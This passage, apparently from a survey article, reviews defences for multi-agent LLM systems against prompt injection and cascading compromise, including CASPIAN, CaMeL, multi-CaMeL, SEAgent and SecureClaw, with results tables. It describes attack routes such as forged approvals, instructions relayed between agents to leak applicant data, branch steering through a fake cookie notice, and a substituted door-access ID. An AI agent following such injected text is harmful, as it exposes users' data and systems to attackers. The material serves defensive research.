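An agent can also obscure the path by rewriting what it reads. *AGATE* (2026), which tests a run-time defence on 153 records of attack chains, identifies rewritten inputs and the legitimate reuse of content as problems for checks that compare content. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) treats any value as hostile if its recorded source cannot be identified, but this could block harmless work.

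### Detecting a cascade in progress

CASPIAN estimates how much one agent's activity helps predict another's behaviour, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It then calculates the two largest singular values of the matrix of these estimates, λ₁ and λ₂, which measure the strength of the two main patterns of influence. A one-way chain has a spectral radius of 0 but a largest singular value above 0, so CASPIAN can respond to one-way spread, which the epidemic growth condition misses.

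The system treats a cascade as possible when λ₁ and λ₁ + λ₂ are both rising and λ₂ is getting closer to λ₁. It measures the gap between λ₁ and λ₂ as g = 1 − λ₂/λ₁. If other signs are strong enough, it raises an alert at once. Otherwise, it keeps monitoring for about 1/g turns, which is about four turns when g = 0.25.

*CASPIAN* reports detecting 87% of attacks in the AutoGen framework at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best of the other graph-based detectors caught 65%, and a language model that read the complete record afterwards caught 71%. Across all frameworks, CASPIAN's detection rate fell from 79% to 61% when it was limited to the messages between agents. The results for another framework, LLM Debate, are inconsistent. One comparison gives a detection rate of 84%, but the rates for the separate types of attack are all between 72% and 76%.

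CASPIAN correctly identified the agent where an attack began in 73% to 86% of successful cascades, depending on the framework and benchmark. It was less reliable at reconstructing the whole spread, correctly naming the origin, the main amplifier and the agent that relayed the attack in only 33% to 51% of cases. Monitoring added less than 1% to the running time. Attribution took between 1.5 and 2.7 turns on average, which is fast enough to interrupt a slow cascade, but a rogue deployment may take only one turn.

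The 5% false-alarm rate comes from a threshold applied to the strongest evidence in each complete run. The live alerts follow different rules, and the paper does not report how often they are wrong. Even a 5% rate could overwhelm an operator. If one run in 1,000 contained an attack, a detector that catches 79% of attacks and flags 5% of attack-free runs would raise about 63 false alerts for every real one.

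CASPIAN can also miss some of the changes that make run-time monitoring necessary. It starts with a map of which agents can influence each other and discards events outside that map. If the map had no link from Copilot to Claude Code, CASPIAN would ignore an attack that created that link through a settings file.

### Suspicious sequences of calls

ChainWatch would turn each tool call into 20 numbers describing features such as the type of action and whether data crosses between servers. A hidden Markov model, which infers unseen states from a series of observations, would then assign the call to one of six attack stages. Finally, ChainWatch would apply a set of rules to the last ten calls. In the GitHub demonstration, for example, the agent read a private file and then put its contents in a public pull request. ChainWatch is meant to recognise that sequence and block the pull request.

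Narayan and colleagues have not yet built the system. They chose the feature values in their five examples by hand, and they still need data to estimate how likely an attack is to move from one stage to another. They expect that a rule about sensitive data and multiple servers could raise false alarms during ordinary business tasks. The examples also do not always follow the design. In a WhatsApp attack, the paper reports a critical alert, but the only rule it says fired produces a warning, which does not block calls.

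### What a record can rule out

A recorded graph shows what happened, but not everything that could have happened. Suppose A completes 10,000 ordinary tasks without mailing a private file to a stranger. This is good evidence about ordinary tasks, but little evidence of what A would do after reading a page designed to make it leak the file.

Records are better at showing that a graph is incomplete. A single recorded transfer between two components disproves a claim that no such transfer is possible. In the MulVAL exercise, the tool's predictions were disproved in this way when machines it had predicted were safe turned out to be compromised. If the log shows B reading from a store that the inventory reserves for A, the analyst can add the missing link and repeat the reachability check. If a link in the graph never appears in the log, the analyst should keep it until software outside the model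 blocks it, as in designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text.

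## Trials of containment

If a cut set is correct, enforcing it will stop the harm even while an upstream component stays compromised. Researchers can test this by leaving the attacker in control of that component, enforcing the cut, and counting the harmful actions that still get through. They also have to count the legitimate tasks that fail, because blocking every action would also stop the harm.

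### A compromised approver

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on a team of four agents. A Supervisor passes each task to a Researcher, which retrieves documents. A Validator then approves or rejects the proposed action, and an Executor carries out approved actions on a database of 1,000 email records. The agents attempted 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each.

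When authorization is on, the Executor itself checks that the approval comes with a signed, single-use token valid for only one task and that a separate policy program permits the action.

| Attack | Authorization | Review bypassed | Unsafe tasks executed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | On | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planted document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59% |
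| Planted document | On | 0% | 0% | 49% |

"Memory poisoning" is a loose name for the first attack. The researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals without calling a language model, so the design guaranteed the 100% bypass rate. That rate doesn't show how easily poisoned memory would mislead a real Validator. The attack is still a clean test of the cut because it gave the attacker complete control of the Validator, and the Executor ran none of the unsafe tasks.

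The forging routine also had the key for signing tokens. When Safin and colleagues tested each check separately, the token stopped none of the unsafe tasks and the policy stopped all of them. A signature shows who approved an action, but not whether the approval was appropriate. The token might still stop an attacker who lacks the key, but the trial did not test this.

The policy in the main runs copied the labels that the researchers used to score the tasks. A perfect score therefore shows that the Executor enforced its policy and that the attack could not bypass it, but not that a company could write a policy that good. A second policy, a handwritten list of permitted actions and the data each may touch, also stopped the attack every time. It didn't use the labels, but the same team wrote it, and it agreed with all 60 of them.

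The planted document contained a fake approval. It never caused an unsafe action, even with authorization off, so this attack did not test the cut. Instead, it led the Validator to reject about half of the safe tasks. The rejection rate was 59% without authorization and 49% with it, but the drop is probably chance, since authorization can only block tasks that the Validator has already approved. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the team would have succeeded with or without authorization.

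Adding an Observer, which uses another call to the same model to delete claims of prior approval, reduced the share of safe tasks blocked from 49% to 7%. The Validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks, or about three of 72, and the Executor stopped them. These are the only cases in which a working model made the wrong decision and the cut contained it. The fake approval was conspicuous, and a subtler one might have fooled the Validator more often.

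### Fixing the plan before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published in 2025, places the cut earlier, between untrusted text and the choice of actions. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder. A planning model sees only this request and writes a short program that fetches the email, has a second model extract an address from it, and sends the reminder to that address. The second model reads the email but cannot call tools, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

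This fixes much of the attack graph before the attacker's text arrives. If a user asks agent A in the two-agent example to summarise a web page and save notes, the program contains only those steps. Text from F cannot make A call R or M, so the file leak is impossible during that task.

The attacker's email could still lead the second model to return the wrong address. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that records where each value came from. A policy can refuse to send mail to an address taken from an untrusted source, or ask the user first. Someone has to write and maintain these policies, and Willison worries that users who see too many requests for approval will say yes to all of them.

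Tallam and Miller (2025) report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that, in its first evaluation, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. They also identify some remaining leaks. For example, if a secret number determines how many times a program fetches a page, the page's access log reveals that number. They propose fixes but do not test them against attacks. A later extension, *CaMeLoT* (2026), adds checks on the plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL applies its policies only when the program calls a tool.

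AgentDojo favours fixed plans, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces 60 tasks that all require such changes. For instance, an online shop might require a login before checkout and email a code that the agent has to look up. The table shows results for GPT-4o, except in the last row.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
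|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent, which updates the agent's permissions as it works | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can approve changes | 30% | 1% |
| Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions | 55% | 9% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models tested, so its perfect security score means little here. The benchmark consists entirely of tasks that fixed plans handle badly, and the models are old, so the 0% completion rate is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The result does show that cutting the link an attacker could use to redirect an agent also prevents the agent from using a login page to decide what to do next.

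A planner can recover some of this flexibility by writing branches for situations it expects. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a leading model's performance when one success in five attempts counts as solving a task, and 28% on the first attempt.

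An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. A plan for browsing the web will usually include a step for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The attack worked without breaching the cut, because the agent took only steps that the planner had written. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably stop the attack.

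### One agent's data as another's instructions

A team of agents can still be compromised when every agent runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three CaMeL agents, in which an orchestrator asks a database agent for information about job applicants and then tells a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction hidden in the database could not change the plans of the orchestrator or the database agent, because both handled it as data. But the orchestrator pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats every request as trusted, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

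Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any hierarchy of two or more such agents, one tool with untrusted output is enough to break the guarantee if users can request ordinary combinations of calls.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving planner reads, and a set of values, which the planner can use but not see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The researchers tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and setting.

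| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The 0.2% is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, and every success came through the gap between agents. The gap is probably more dangerous than this rate suggests, because the benchmark was adapted from one for single agents and an attacker could target the gap deliberately. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so its results don't show whether CaMeL works.

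The fixed plans reduced usefulness much more than the extra rule about requests did. On 112 tasks from an industrial benchmark, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered these rates by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. In some of these, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without adjusting.

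The guarantee covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one parent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and loops to later work. In the two-agent example, B acts on a note in S rather than a request from A, so multi-CaMeL as it stands would not cover the path to a rogue deployment in either version.

### Rules over a growing graph

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, which leaves agents free to choose their steps but checks each tool call before it runs. During each round, SEAgent builds a graph that starts from the user's request and adds a link for every tool call, database lookup and message between agents. Each component has fixed labels, such as whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its actions are. Rules forbid certain paths through the graph. One rule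 blocks any moderately or highly sensitive action that follows an agent's reading of unfiltered outside text, however many agents lie in between.

This is close to checking reachability at every step, on links that have actually appeared. The tools don't all have to be listed in advance, as long as someone labels each new tool before an agent uses it.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On a second benchmark, the undefended rate ranged from 7% to 80% depending on the type of attack, and SEAgent again stopped every attack. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different benchmarks. In a set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before taking a sensitive action. With its memory component switched on, the share of correct tool calls fell from 73% to 68%. The checks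 took a few milliseconds.

The security and usefulness tests used different tasks, so they don't measure how many legitimate AgentDojo tasks the rules would block. For example, paying a bill after reading it from a file could look just like an attack. The researchers switched the rules off in the multi-agent usefulness test, so it measured only running time and the effect of the memory component.

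SEAgent assumes honest tools, which is a more basic limitation for this subject. If an attacker takes over a tool labeled "trusted", no rule about untrusted sources applies to it. The graph also resets each round, so if B reads S in a later round, the result depends on the label that someone gave S beforehand, as in toxic flow analysis.

### Labels that never come off

SEAgent's reset keeps the "untrusted" mark from spreading until nearly every action looks suspicious, a problem security researchers call label creep. Suppose A reads one web page in the morning and B reads A's notes before each deployment. A strict rule against deploying after reading untrusted text would stop B from ever deploying again, even if everything A read was harmless.

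Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much the layout of a team of agents affects the usefulness lost to information-flow control in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Information-flow control labels data and restricts where labelled data may go. They simulated it without language models, using tasks of up to 20 tool calls, some of which depended on the results of others. An agent that received sensitive data was marked as sensitive for the rest of the task, and so was everything it passed on. The loss of usefulness was the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or were made by an agent already marked as sensitive.

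One study compared a full mesh, a star, a ring, a hierarchy and five random networks with an ideal layout that had only the links each task needed. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the ideal layout, the hierarchy 4 and the ring 3. The mesh matched the ideal. Across the nine layouts, loss fell as link density rose, with a rank correlation of −0.96. In sparse networks, data has to pass through intermediate agents, which each pick up the mark.

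These gaps are small compared with the loss of at least 20% that occurs even in the ideal layout, because the four sensitive calls themselves count towards the loss. The measure overstates the harm to users, since a real policy would allow many marked calls. Gregory and colleagues conclude that good design cannot replace a safe way of removing labels, which they leave to future work.

Spreading the same work over more agents reduced the loss because each agent saw less. But a full mesh has 10 links to monitor with five agents and 190 with 20. Giving the sensitive tools to the same few agents helped in every layout and requires no extra links.

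The preference for dense networks conflicts with contagion models, in which corruption grows more easily in a mesh than in a ring. Those models assume that agents can pass corruption to all their neighbours, whereas agents in the simulation send only what the task requires. A mesh is the better choice only if software can enforce this limit.

Never removing a label is another form of the monotonicity assumption. The assumption causes some false alarms when an attack graph is used for analysis. When software enforces the same graph on a running system, each false path may lead it to block a legitimate task.

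### What each cut lets through

Enforcing rules on agents' actions can block unsafe actions without preventing data leaks between agents. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) therefore place safeguards at two points and assume that the attacker controls everything between them. A gateway replaces sensitive data with reference numbers and a short summary before any agent sees it. A separate executor performs only the exact action that a policy has approved, so changing the recipient afterwards voids the approval. With GPT-4o-mini, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 31% to 0.6%, and leaks on another benchmark fell from 94% to 3%. Faramesh, a rival defence, stopped every attack on a third benchmark but leaked data as often as the undefended agent.

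| Defence | Where it cuts | Measured cost | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safin and colleagues | Between approval and action | None, with a policy that matched every label | A permitted action with false content |
| CaMeL | Between untrusted text and the choice of actions | 13 to 22 points of task success; all open-ended tasks in one benchmark | False values; branch steering |
| SEAgent | On paths from untrusted sources to sensitive actions | Two ordinary tasks blocked; unknown on AgentDojo | Attacks through a tool labelled as trusted |
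| Ma and Schmid | Between raw data and agents, and before each action | 9 points of AgentDojo task success | A wrong action that the policy allows |

False content inside an authorized action is the hardest of these to block. Ji and colleagues demonstrated it against CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The plan was correct, but an attacker had added text to the message that substituted a different ID, so the agent gave the attacker access. A strict policy could refuse any ID that comes from a message, but it would also block the owner's legitimate request, which told the agent to use an ID from a message.

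Cutting a link cannot solve this, because the user needs the link. The system has to check the content against a reliable source, as the message screening in *From Spark to Fire* did with its record of confirmed claims. For the front door, the source might be a list of family members' IDs.

The same problem limits the best cut in the two-agent example. An administrator could let B deploy only software that a person has reviewed, and enforce this outside the model. That would stop the attacker's own code however thoroughly A, S and B were compromised, with little disruption to ordinary work. But a false note in S could still lead B to reinstall an older version that someone reviewed last year, before anyone knew about its security hole.
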